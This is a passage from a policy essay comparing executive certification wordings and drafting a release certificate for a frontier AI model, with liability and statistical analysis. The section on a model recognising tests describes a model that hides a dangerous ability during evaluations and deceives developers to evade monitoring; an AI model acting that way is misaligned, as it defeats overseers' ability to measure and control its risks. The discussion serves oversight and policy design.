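The annual report on internal controls would help less because it covers only financial reporting. Investors would also see most of this information only quarterly or annually, and a company could release and withdraw a model between reports.

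## How the wordings compare on liability and the duty to investigate

A company that wants its executives to certify something new can borrow wording from any of the older forms or from the American AI bills. The table compares the main ones. The adverse fact differs from row to row. It may be an error in a report or a skipped test in a batch record. For the two statements on whole systems of controls, it is a serious weakness in those controls, and for the Class III certification, it is a reported problem with similar devices.

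"Punishable" means the signatory may personally face a penalty or damages for the false certificate. The table leaves out penalties on the company and charges over the product itself, as in *Park*. It assumes that courts count wilful blindness as knowledge but do not read constructive knowledge into a qualifier.

| Certificate | Object | Qualifier | Fault standard for the signatory | Knew | Suspected and avoided asking | Would have found it by reasonable inquiry | Could not have found it that way |
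|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302, accuracy | A financial report | "Based on my knowledge" | Severe recklessness in investors' suits; unsettled for the SEC | False, punishable | False, punishable | True | True |
| Section 302, controls | Officers' own work on disclosure controls | None | The same | May be true | False if she blocked the information, punishable | False if no procedure brought it to her; punishment uncertain | Probably true |
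| Section 906 | A financial report | None | Knowledge | False, punishable | False, punishable | False | False |
| Canadian officer's certificate | Company filings | Knowledge, after "reasonable diligence" | Negligence, according to Blakes | False, punishable | False, punishable | False, punishable | True |
| US water-permit certificate | A permit application or report | Knowledge and belief, after asking particular people | Knowledge | False, punishable | False, punishable | False if she asked nobody, arguably punishable | True |
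| US management report | Financial controls | Reasonable assurance | Severe recklessness in investors' suits | False, punishable | False, punishable | False | False on the stricter reading of the SEC's release |
| British board declaration | All material controls | None required | None in the Code | False | False | False | False |
| Qualified Person's batch certificate | Manufacture of one batch | None | Varies by country | False, may be punishable | False, may be punishable | False, may be punishable | False, may be punishable |
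| EU device declaration | A device | None | None in Article 19 | False | False | False | False |
| Canadian device attestation | Evidence the company holds | None | None; the company may lose its licence | False | False | False | Probably false if the result was on file |
| US truthful-and-accurate statement | A submission to the FDA | Belief, "to the best of my knowledge" | Knowledge and wilfulness | False, punishable | False, punishable | True | True |
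| US Class III certification | A search, awareness of problems and a summary | Knowledge, for the summary only | Knowledge and wilfulness | False, punishable | False, punishable | False; punishable if she knew she had not searched | True |
| SB 1047 statement (vetoed) | The company's compliance | None | None in the bill; other law covers false documents | False, punishable under other law | False, perhaps punishable under other law | False | False |
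| FRONTIER Act verifier's certificate (proposed) | An outside assessment report | None | Knowledge | False, punishable | False, punishable | False | False |

### What a narrow object makes possible

Within a single form, such as the section 302 or Class III certificate, drafters tend to put the knowledge qualifier on facts the signatory can't check. The unqualified parts mostly concern her own actions, so she can sign them without relying much on what others tell her.

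Some unqualified statements cover something very broad, such as a whole financial report, a device or a company's compliance with a statute. The rules governing them don't clearly expose the signatory to a personal penalty for an error she could not have found. Section 906 and the FRONTIER Act punish only knowing violations, and the EU device rules make the manufacturer responsible. People can sign these statements because an innocent mistake is unlikely to lead to a personal penalty.

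A Qualified Person has less protection of that kind, since a country may be able to suspend her even if she was careful. She can still sign, partly because she vouches only that one finished batch meets approved limits.

The pump executive could narrow her certificate in the same way. Instead of certifying that "this pump has no serious safety defect," which covers faults nobody has thought of, she could certify that "the file contains a pass for each of the 14 tests in the approved plan," which covers 14 entries she can count. But the battery test may not be one of the 14, so somebody else has to take responsibility for the plan.

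Narrowing the certification statement also makes it easier to punish an executive who suspected nothing and never asked, because she is most likely to be punished over a certificate that includes a claim about something she did.

### What it costs to look

Suppose a product has a hidden defect with probability 0.10. An inquiry costs the executive 1 and finds 80% of defects. If she finds one, she delays the launch, which costs her 20. Being punished for a false certificate costs her 100. She signs unless she has found a defect, and every defect that ships is later discovered.

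If she looks, she pays 1 for the inquiry. She finds a defect with probability 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, so the expected cost of delay is 0.08 × 20 = 1.6. These costs total 2.6. She misses a defect with probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and the wording determines whether she is liable for it.

| Wording | Expected cost of not looking | Expected cost of looking |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge only | 0 | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 |
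| Inquiry clause | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 |
| Unqualified, with strict liability | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 1 + 1.6 + (0.02 × 100) = 4.6 |

Under the actual-knowledge wording, the executive is better off by 2.6 if she doesn't investigate. Investigating makes her better off by 7.4 under the inquiry clause and by 5.4 under strict liability.

The difference of 2 is the expected cost of the defects she looked for and missed. She bears that cost under strict liability, but under the inquiry clause it falls on the people the defects injure, unless they can recover it from the company. If each shipped defect does 100 of harm, those people face an expected loss of 2 under the inquiry clause and 10 under the actual-knowledge wording, where nobody looks for defects. Even under strict liability, a fine paid to the government doesn't compensate them.

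Strict liability also gives her a reason to look harder, because she bears the expected cost of 2 from missed defects. Suppose a better inquiry costs 2 and finds 95% of defects, so that the expected cost is 1.9 for delay and 0.5 for missed defects. Under strict liability, her total falls from 4.6 to 4.4, so she pays for the better inquiry. Under the inquiry clause, her total rises from 2.6 to 3.9, so she keeps the cheaper inquiry unless a court would find it inadequate.

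Strict liability is easier to accept when the certification covers less. If the executive certifies only what is in the test file, a check costing 1 might catch 99% of errors. With the same 0.10 chance of an error, her expected penalty after the check falls from 2 to 0.1.

### When wilful blindness changes the result

With the original numbers, wilful blindness does not change the result under the actual-knowledge wording, because a probability of 0.10 is not the "high probability" that *Global-Tech* requires. But suppose rumours of battery trouble raise the executive's own estimate to 0.70, and she tells her staff to keep the results from her. If a court treats her as knowing, the expected cost of not looking is 0.70 × 100 = 70, compared with 1 + (0.70 × 0.80 × 20) = 12.2 for looking. She should look even if prosecutors could prove wilful blindness only one time in five, because the expected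 cost of not looking would still be 0.20 × 70 = 14.

The doctrine does little about an executive who, before she had any suspicion, arranged never to hear test results. Parameswaran describes a common worry among legal scholars that requiring intent, instead of imposing strict liability, encourages people to stay ignorant. Simons (2022) finds the doctrine justifiable in principle but "highly problematic in practice", and wants courts to narrow it or suspend it until research shows they can apply it accurately and fairly.

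People judging others may also be more lenient than the doctrine implies. In the laboratory experiment in *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2013), one participant divided money with another and could choose not to learn how the division would affect the other person. When the outcome was unfair, third parties punished participants less if they had stayed ignorant than if they had made the same choice knowingly. The stakes were small and nobody had signed anything, but a jury with similar instincts would treat willful ignorance more leniently than the example suggests.

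### Liability rules and the incentive to find out

Economists have compared strict liability and negligence for people who do not yet know how dangerous their activity is. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, both Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, and a paper by Kaplow and Shavell from the same year concluded that strict liability leads to the socially best amount of information and care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that the earlier models assumed no insurance.

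A negligence rule has less predictable effects. Kaplow and Shavell argued that it gives people too much reason to gather information, because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability. Shavell found that the result depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts judge the decision to become informed as well as the care taken.

The example also shows the inquiry clause leading to too much inquiry. If a shipped defect does 100 of harm, the expected loss is 10 without inquiry and 3.6 with it, made up of 1.6 from delay and 2 from defects the inquiry misses. Inquiry therefore benefits society if it costs less than 6.4. An executive under strict liability would spend up to the same amount. Under the inquiry clause she would spend up to 8.4, because she is not liable for the defects the inquiry misses. A court could avoid the waste by holding that "reasonable" inquiry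 does not include one that costs 7.

Companies also decide how much to test before anyone signs, and a duty to disclose the results can discourage testing. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) modelled firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. A firm has more reason to test if it may keep bad results private, so mandatory disclosure reduces testing when firms face no liability or are liable only for negligence. But it also means consumers learn more from the tests that firms do run, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference in their model because consumers expect full compensation for any harm.

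Certificates like the FDA's truthful-and-accurate statement have this weakness. A pump maker that runs the battery test must report the failure, but one that never runs it has no result to leave out. *Choosing Ignorance*, a Cornell Law Review article, similarly argues that a manufacturer of toxic products that does no research can generally avoid liability, because injured people and government programmes are unlikely to do the research. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability rules should make corporations rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. An inquiry clause could help only if "inquiry" includes running missing tests as well as reading old results.

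There is also an argument for negligence. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, Jacob and Shapira (2022) argue that negligence suits bring out information that warns customers away from risky companies. They are responding to the standard economic view that strict liability is easier to administer and reduces risk better, partly because it also affects how much of a risky activity people undertake. Their argument probably extends to certificates, because a dispute over whether the executive inquired would expose how the company tests its products, while a strict-liability case could end once someone had proved the defect.

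### Refusal, detection and who pays

In the example, the executive always signs when her inquiry finds nothing. The chance of a hidden defect is then still 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2%, so under strict liability her signature carries an expected penalty of about 2.2. A real executive might refuse to sign or demand more pay. The company might then find someone who worries less, perhaps because they understand the product less well.

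Many defects also never come to light. If regulators trace only one in five to a certificate, not looking costs 2 under either the inquiry clause or strict liability, less than the cost of looking. Looking becomes worthwhile when they trace more than 26% under the inquiry clause, or about 33% under strict liability. Even before any defect appears, regulators can also check whether she inquired, which would raise the cost of not looking under the inquiry clause.

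A larger penalty can offset poor detection in this simple example, but it may not always do so. *Willful Ignorance in Legal Contexts* (Dong, 2025) models a lawmaker, a principal who wants a task done, and an agent who can choose not to learn whether the task is illegal. In the model, when inquiry is imperfect, there may be some socially desirable inquiry that no penalty can bring about.

The signatory may not have to pay the whole penalty herself. If her company covers 90 of the 100, not looking costs her 1 under strict liability and looking costs 2.8, so she has no financial reason to look. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite a study by Black, Cheffins and Klausner that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to pay out of their own pockets. Executives, rather than outside directors, sign most certificates, but they often have similar insurance.

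Insurance can discourage people from learning about a risk even when the information is free. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, someone who learns about a risk may discover that she faces a high cost, while someone who stays uninformed can insure against both that possibility and the accident. Their analysis excludes uninsurable penalties, so the threat of prison under section 906, or of suspension for a Qualified Person, may preserve an incentive to investigate where insurance would weaken it.

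### Experiments on what people sign

Experiments on attestation mostly test whether people lie about facts they already know. The best-known result comes from a 2012 paper in the journal PNAS by Shu and colleagues, which reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect in six studies with 5,794 people. One of the six was a direct replication of an experiment from the 2012 paper, with 1,235 participants instead of the original 101.

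The team, which included all five original authors, also re-examined the 2012 field experiment on car insurance. The two groups' average odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which cast doubt on the random assignment. PNAS retracted the paper in September 2021 (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*).

In one of the retracted paper's declarations, participants stated that they had "carefully examined" the form (an inquiry clause) and that it was correct "to the best of my knowledge and belief" (a knowledge qualifier). The researchers varied where the declaration appeared and whether participants saw it, but did not test what those words added.

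Better evidence on wording comes from Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who earned money in an online task and reported their income for a 35% tax. Ten of the oaths significantly increased honest reporting. Their preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good* (2024), gives the share of income that participants reported under each wording:

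| What participants promised | Average share of income reported |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% |
| Honest information in the study, sworn on their honour | 84.5% |
| Honest information in the study | 85.0% |
| Honest information, after acknowledging that the study forbade misreporting | 89.4% |
| Honest information when reporting final income from the task | 89.7% |

Naming the specific act worked best, which modestly supports a narrow object. Adding solemn language to the plain promise did not make it more effective, and retyping the oath worked about as well as ticking a box. The effects were small, and the surveyed experts failed to predict the most effective wordings, so drafters have reason to be cautious about trusting their intuition. Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, who co-wrote the retracted paper, also co-wrote this preprint, but it credits only Zickfeld with managing and analysing the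 data.

Other results are mixed. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, offering future managers an oath to sign reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, although the evidence for this overall drop was weak (p = 0.070 on a one-sided test). *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small average benefit across several studies but an increase in dishonesty in one. In a field test on Guatemala's tax website, described in *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, requiring some taxpayers to type their names under a promise to fill out the form honestly had no detectable effect.

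None of the 21 oaths contained a knowledge qualifier or an inquiry clause, and the participants already knew what they had earned. In a test closer to the pump executive's position, participants would sign different wordings and could pay to uncover a hidden fact. The sworn statements of 2002 can't be used to compare wordings, because the SEC gave every officer the same form.

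## A draft certificate for a frontier model release

No experiment has compared the wordings a company might use when it releases an AI model, so a drafter has to work from older executive certifications. The certificate below is an illustration written for this reference, and no law or company has adopted it.

This draft certificate is for the company whose tester found that, after a few hours of extra training, a copy of its model would explain how to make a nerve agent. The company wants to sell version 4.1 of the model to businesses, which will use it on the company's servers and can pay to train their own copies further. The chief technology officer signs the certificate because she has the authority to delay the release.

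### What the signatory can check herself

> (a) This certificate covers version 4.1, offered to business customers on our servers, including the service that lets them train it further. It is based on the evidence in the release file as of 6 p.m. on 1 June.

This clause has no qualifier because she can check everything in it within minutes. The deployment setting determines which results matter. If customers couldn't train the model further, the tester's finding would be much less worrying. A company could also certify a model for one use and later sell it for another. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, treats a new fine-tuning service, a release of the model's weights or a new feature as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new risk assessment. The same changes could require a new certificate.

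The clause covers only release to customers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group ARI, would also regulate a developer's internal use of its models, because a model can become dangerously capable before the public has access to it. An executive would have to sign a separate certificate for internal use, probably months before the one for release.

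A cut-off date makes it easier to establish what she should have considered. But she could choose a date just before a bad result arrives, so the duty to correct in clause (g) starts at the cut-off, not when she signs.

> (b) I have read in full the 11 test reports and two written dissents listed in Annex 1.

The executive knows whether she has read the reports and dissents, so this clause needs no qualifier either. If she has read only a four-page summary, she can't sign the clause. A dissent is a note from an employee who thinks a report is wrong or the release should wait. Once she has certified that she read a dissent, she can't claim it never reached her.

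The clause covers only the documents on the list. It may lead some employees to file long dissents to protect themselves and some managers to discourage dissent.

The company may also need to remove details from the public version. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that the bill would let developers redact their transparency reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. A detailed account of how testers obtained dangerous help would help an attacker, but a regulator should see the full text.

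### Asking for missing results

> (c) Between 25 May and 1 June, I wrote to the head of testing, all 23 people who designed, ran or reviewed tests, the head of security and the lead outside evaluator. I asked whether they knew of any result that was missing from the release file and made the model look more dangerous, including results they doubted and results from unfinished tests or tests outside the official plan. Annex 2 contains their answers and names anyone who did not reply.

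This inquiry clause covers everyone who worked on the tests, because the head of testing may not know about a file in one tester's folder. It also covers tests outside the plan, because that tester may have run her test on her own initiative. The people asked can answer in subcertifications.

The chief technology officer can't make an honest mistake about whether she sent 26 people a question, so a penalty for knowing falsehood is enough here. The clause doesn't help if the tester lies or doesn't realise that her result belongs to version 4.1.

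### Controls and their gaps

> (d) Our controls give reasonable assurance that adverse test results reach me before release. Reasonable assurance here means a high but not absolute level of confidence, enough to satisfy a careful person who would personally be harmed by a missing result. In May, our internal auditors traced 400 test runs from the computer logs to the release file and found two missing. The controls do not cover tests that staff run on their own machines.

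The definition is deliberately stricter than the "prudent officials" test in American securities law, because strangers bear most of the harm if a company loses track of a nerve-agent result, whereas the company bears most of the loss if it loses track of its own money. A company that considered only its own losses would spend too little on checks.

The audit figures let a reader judge the claim. Two missing results in 400 may be acceptable if both were duplicates, but not if both concerned chemical weapons. The exception also shows where a result could still be hidden, but it has to be small. If staff ran half the tests on their own machines, the company could not claim reasonable assurance even if it fully disclosed the gap.

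### A belief with stated grounds

> (e) For each risk in Annex 3, I believe the model is below the threshold stated there. For chemical weapons, the threshold is that a skilled user gets serious help in no more than 1 attempt in 100, even after any further training our service allows. My grounds are 300 independent attempts by experts, none of which succeeded. The annex lists every adverse result I know of, the tests we considered but did not run, and my main reasons for doubt.

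The certificate does not use the word "safe" because probably no one could truthfully certify a general-purpose model as safe. Other people can at least test a claim about a threshold.

She states a belief because the claim goes beyond her evidence. It covers any further training the service allows, while the experts may have tried only one method. The company could remove this gap by limiting the threshold to the tests in its plan, but the certificate would then be true even if customers could repeat what the tester did.

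"I believe" is also better here than "to my knowledge", because she can't truthfully sign it if she thinks the model is probably above the threshold. Stating her grounds makes it harder to argue under *Omnicare* that her opinion is misleading, and could help the company use the good-faith exception in California's SB 53.

The list of adverse results does have a knowledge qualifier, since she can't list results she has never heard of. Clause (c) makes it harder for her to benefit from not knowing. The certificate also lists the tests the company did not run, because a company that avoids a test has no bad result to disclose.

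The company sets its own thresholds in this draft, so it could raise one that its model exceeds. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be patterned on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The executive could then compare her model with a public limit, as a Qualified Person does with a batch of medicine. Without a common scale, the annex should at least show any threshold that has changed since the last release.

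### What 300 clean trials support

If the model gave serious help in 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely. If no failures are seen in 300 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. A bound calculated this way falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

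With no failures in n trials, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly 3/n.

| Failures | Independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure would raise the bound above the company's threshold, so the executive could no longer rely on these 300 trials to support her belief.

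The trials also have to be independent. If the experts asked 30 questions ten times each, and the model nearly always responded to a repeated question the same way, they would have learned little more than from 30 trials. The bound could then be close to 9.5%.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

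The calculation applies only to the conditions of the test. If the experts trained their copies for one hour and the tester trained hers for five, the clean trials provide no evidence about her copy. They also provide no evidence about other languages, other software connected to the model, or uses that nobody tried.

### Exceptions, refusal and correction

> (f) I certify all of the above. / I certify the above with the exceptions listed below. / I decline to certify, for the reasons given below. (Delete two.)

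An executive with doubts about one risk should not have to choose between signing a false certificate and resigning. This clause lets her state an exception, and the rest of the wording stays fixed so that readers notice the exception.

However, a company could treat exceptions as a formality. If she can't certify the chemical-weapons threshold, the release should wait until an independent board committee has considered her reasons and approved the release in writing. Some companies may soon have such a committee. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no government certification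 process.

> (g) If I learn, or have reason to believe, that any statement above was wrong or has become wrong since the cut-off date, I will tell the board committee and the regulator within four business days.

The duty covers constructive knowledge, so she can't ignore a run of customer complaints just because none of them proves anything. The deadline comes from ARI, which would give developers four business days to report a material change in how far they have automated AI research. ARI adapted it from the SEC's rules for listed companies.

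ARI would penalise knowingly false statements but protect a developer that corrects its own errors in good faith. The certificate needs the same protection, or an executive who discovers the tester's file in July will have a reason to hide it. The deadline applies only to giving notice. If customers can get help with a nerve agent, the company should switch off the training service the same day. If the executive leaves, her duty under the certificate must pass to someone else.

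### Four wordings for one release

Suppose the experts' 300 attempts produced no failures, the release went ahead and customers could repeat what the tester did. The chief technology officer could have been in any of the four knowledge states when she signed:

1. The tester had told her about the nerve-agent result.
2. She had heard that the extra-training tests went badly, and she told her staff to keep the details from her.
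3. She suspected nothing and never asked the testers, who would have told her.
4. She asked everyone, but the tester had saved the result under an older model's name. The tester believed it came from that model and honestly answered that nothing was missing.

The table compares the draft with three shorter certificates. In the first three cases, she signs the draft without exceptions and leaves the result out of the annex.

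| Her position | The draft | "To my knowledge, this model poses no serious risk" | "Our controls give reasonable assurance that serious risks come to light before release" | "This model is safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew | False, because she left out a result she knew of | False | May be true, because the result reached her | False |
| Suspected it and avoided asking | False, because she did not ask the testers | True on the bare words; false if wilful blindness counts as knowledge | False if her instruction blocked the result | False |
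| Would have found it by reasonable inquiry | False, because she did not ask the testers | True, unless the law reads in constructive knowledge | False if nothing else would have brought the result to her | False |
| Could not have found it that way | True, if the controls were otherwise sound | True | Probably true | False |

Only the draft is false in the first three cases and true in the fourth.

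In the fourth case, the certificate is true even though customers can get help with a nerve agent, so anyone injured would need a claim against the company that did not depend on a false certificate. If the certificate instead said "This model is safe," it would be false, but it would be false whether the executive had been careful or had lied.

The draft has another weakness. Suppose the tester discloses her result, and the executive lists it in the annex, sincerely decides it was a fluke, and signs. Every statement in the certificate may be true, so the public must rely on someone who can stop the release to read the annex.

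### When the model recognises a test

A model that detects a test may refuse a dangerous request that it would answer for a customer. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The U.S. House text excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out. A tester who deliberately provoked such behaviour might therefore have no incident to report, but her finding would still belong in the release file.

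This kind of behaviour puts more cases in the fourth knowledge state. In the nerve-agent example, at least one employee has seen the bad result. If the model hides the ability from every tester, no employee has seen a bad result, and the executive can be wrong even after receiving 26 honest answers.

It also weakens the statistics. Suppose the model always refuses when it recognises a test, and otherwise gives dangerous help with probability p. If it recognises a share d of the tests, the experts will see failures at a rate of (1 − d) × p. Their 300 clean trials limit that rate to about 1%. If the model recognised half the tests, p, the failure rate with customers, could be about 2%, and if it recognised 90%, about 10%. If it recognised every test, the trials would set no limit on p, however many the experts ran.

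The company can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test. Suppose the reasoning mentions a test in 60 of the 300 attempts. A cautious executive would set those aside, leaving 240 attempts and an upper bound of 1.2%. That is above the threshold, so she would need about 60 more attempts without such signs before relying on the results. Even then, the model might recognise a test without mentioning it. In clause (e), she should list the 60 attempts among her reasons for doubt and state whether the company also tried tests that looked like ordinary customer requests.

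The boundary between the third and fourth states will move as testing improves. If other developers routinely disguise their tests and this company doesn't, a hidden ability may count as one that reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

### When AI agents run the tests

Clause (c) depends on people who remember what happened in the tests. If AI agents design, run and grade the tests, there may be few such people. ARI similarly argues that in AI research generally, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, just when outsiders most need to know about it.

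Suppose agents run 4,000 attempts and employees check a random 5% of the grades. If an agent has wrongly marked one dangerous answer as harmless, there is a 5% chance that an employee will check it. With ten such errors, the chance that an employee will check at least one is only about 40%. The supervisor can then truthfully tell the executive that she knows of no missing result.

The executive could also ask the agents her question. They may keep complete logs, which are easier to search than 23 people's memories. But an agent has no career or freedom to lose if its answer is false. If it runs on an earlier version of the model it is testing, it may also miss the same things that model misses.

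ARI's proposed disclosures could partly remedy this. Developers would report what share of the agents' output a person had examined, whether supervisors had enough time and information to check the work, and whether people could and did intervene before anyone used it. ARI designed these measures for quarterly reports on automated research, but clause (d) could apply them to tests. Clause (c) should then name a person responsible for each group of agents. If nobody can explain how the agents reached a result, the executive should list that result as an exception.

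A high review rate could also mislead readers. An employee who approves 600 grades a day has technically examined them all, but probably hasn't thought much about any of them.

### The case for personal liability

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol and invests in Anthropic and xAI, wants AI executives to face personal legal consequences. In *Giorgos Tsetis* (2026), he argues that a safety checklist sets out what a company should test, while leaders who are personally exposed worry about what the list leaves out and make sure that problems reach them early. His evidence is mostly his own experience, and supplements are much easier to test than frontier models. But he describes the behaviour that an inquiry clause is supposed to encourage.

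Tsetis accepts that nobody can guarantee an AI system is safe. He would hold leaders responsible when they release a system despite knowing of serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems. The draft certificate would help prove that an executive had read a warning or concealed a result. It would help less with underfunding, unless the shortage weakened the controls or left obvious gaps in the list of tests.

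He leaves open whether liability should be civil or criminal. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk* argues that existing criminal law may be enough and that state prosecutors could use it. If so, punishing a reckless executive wouldn't require a certificate. But a prosecutor would still have to find out who knew what in a company with hundreds of employees, and a dated list of questions and answers would make that easier.

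Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed much harsher penalties in a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, certain company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. A recklessness standard for false release certificates would cover an executive who heard a rumour of bad results and signed without following it up. But a sentence that long might also deter careful people from taking the job.

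### Auditors instead of executives

An executive who wants to release a model is judging her own company's work, and supporters of independent audits would rather someone else judged it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* favours the approach in the White House accord, under which companies choose their own auditors without government licensing. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises, and that audits would help courts distinguish negligence from a blind spot in best practice.

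Others think outside review has to be compulsory. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes barring the release of a powerful model that fails it. The think tank points out that developers can withdraw from voluntary review, and that the federal body conducting it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of only $15 million. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would also require independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would have independent evaluators review models routinely and let the government block a release that posed certain imminent catastrophic risks.

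A compulsory review can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The review would therefore constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time.

Private auditors have their own incentives, as two commentaries by people whose firms sell such audits acknowledge. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both firms would probably gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, but that doesn't make the concern wrong. ARI would route audit fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an auditor's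 revenue could come from one developer and require auditors to rotate.

The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out not to have acceptable risk mitigation. The verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A careful verifier could therefore lose its licence because a model hid an ability during tests. This gives verifiers a strong reason to look for hidden abilities, but it may also discourage good firms from applying.

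Audits and certificates can support each other. An auditor can check whether all 26 people received the question and whether the 300 trials were independent. The executive can order employees to answer and can delay the release before any auditor has finished a report. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, proposes using both, along with internal controls and an oversight body. The main danger in combining them is that each signatory relies on the other. Clause (e) therefore requires the executive to give her own grounds, and "the auditor approved it" should not be enough.

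### Boilerplate and refusal to sign

The certificate may become boilerplate by the third release, as critics said of Canada's officers' certificates. The draft requires dates, names and numbers partly because they are harder to reuse. If the company added a new training service but its stated reasons for doubt stayed identical, a regulator would have reason to ask why.

Some people would respond with too much information instead. A nervous tester could report 200 anomalies, nearly all trivial, so that nobody could blame her later, and the important one might be hard to find. The company could ask each person to rank the three most serious results and attach the rest.

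Executives might also refuse to sign. Few did in 2002, but they were swearing to financial reports, and only to the best of their knowledge. They could also rely on established accounting rules. Nobody has comparable experience judging the chance that a new model will help someone make a nerve agent. The draft gives a careful executive less reason to refuse than a certificate calling the model "safe" would, because her statement can still be true if she asks the right people and misses something.

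If an executive declines to sign, the company could replace her with someone more willing. Her written refusal should therefore go to the board committee and the regulator, and any later signatory should have to list it among the dissents they have read.
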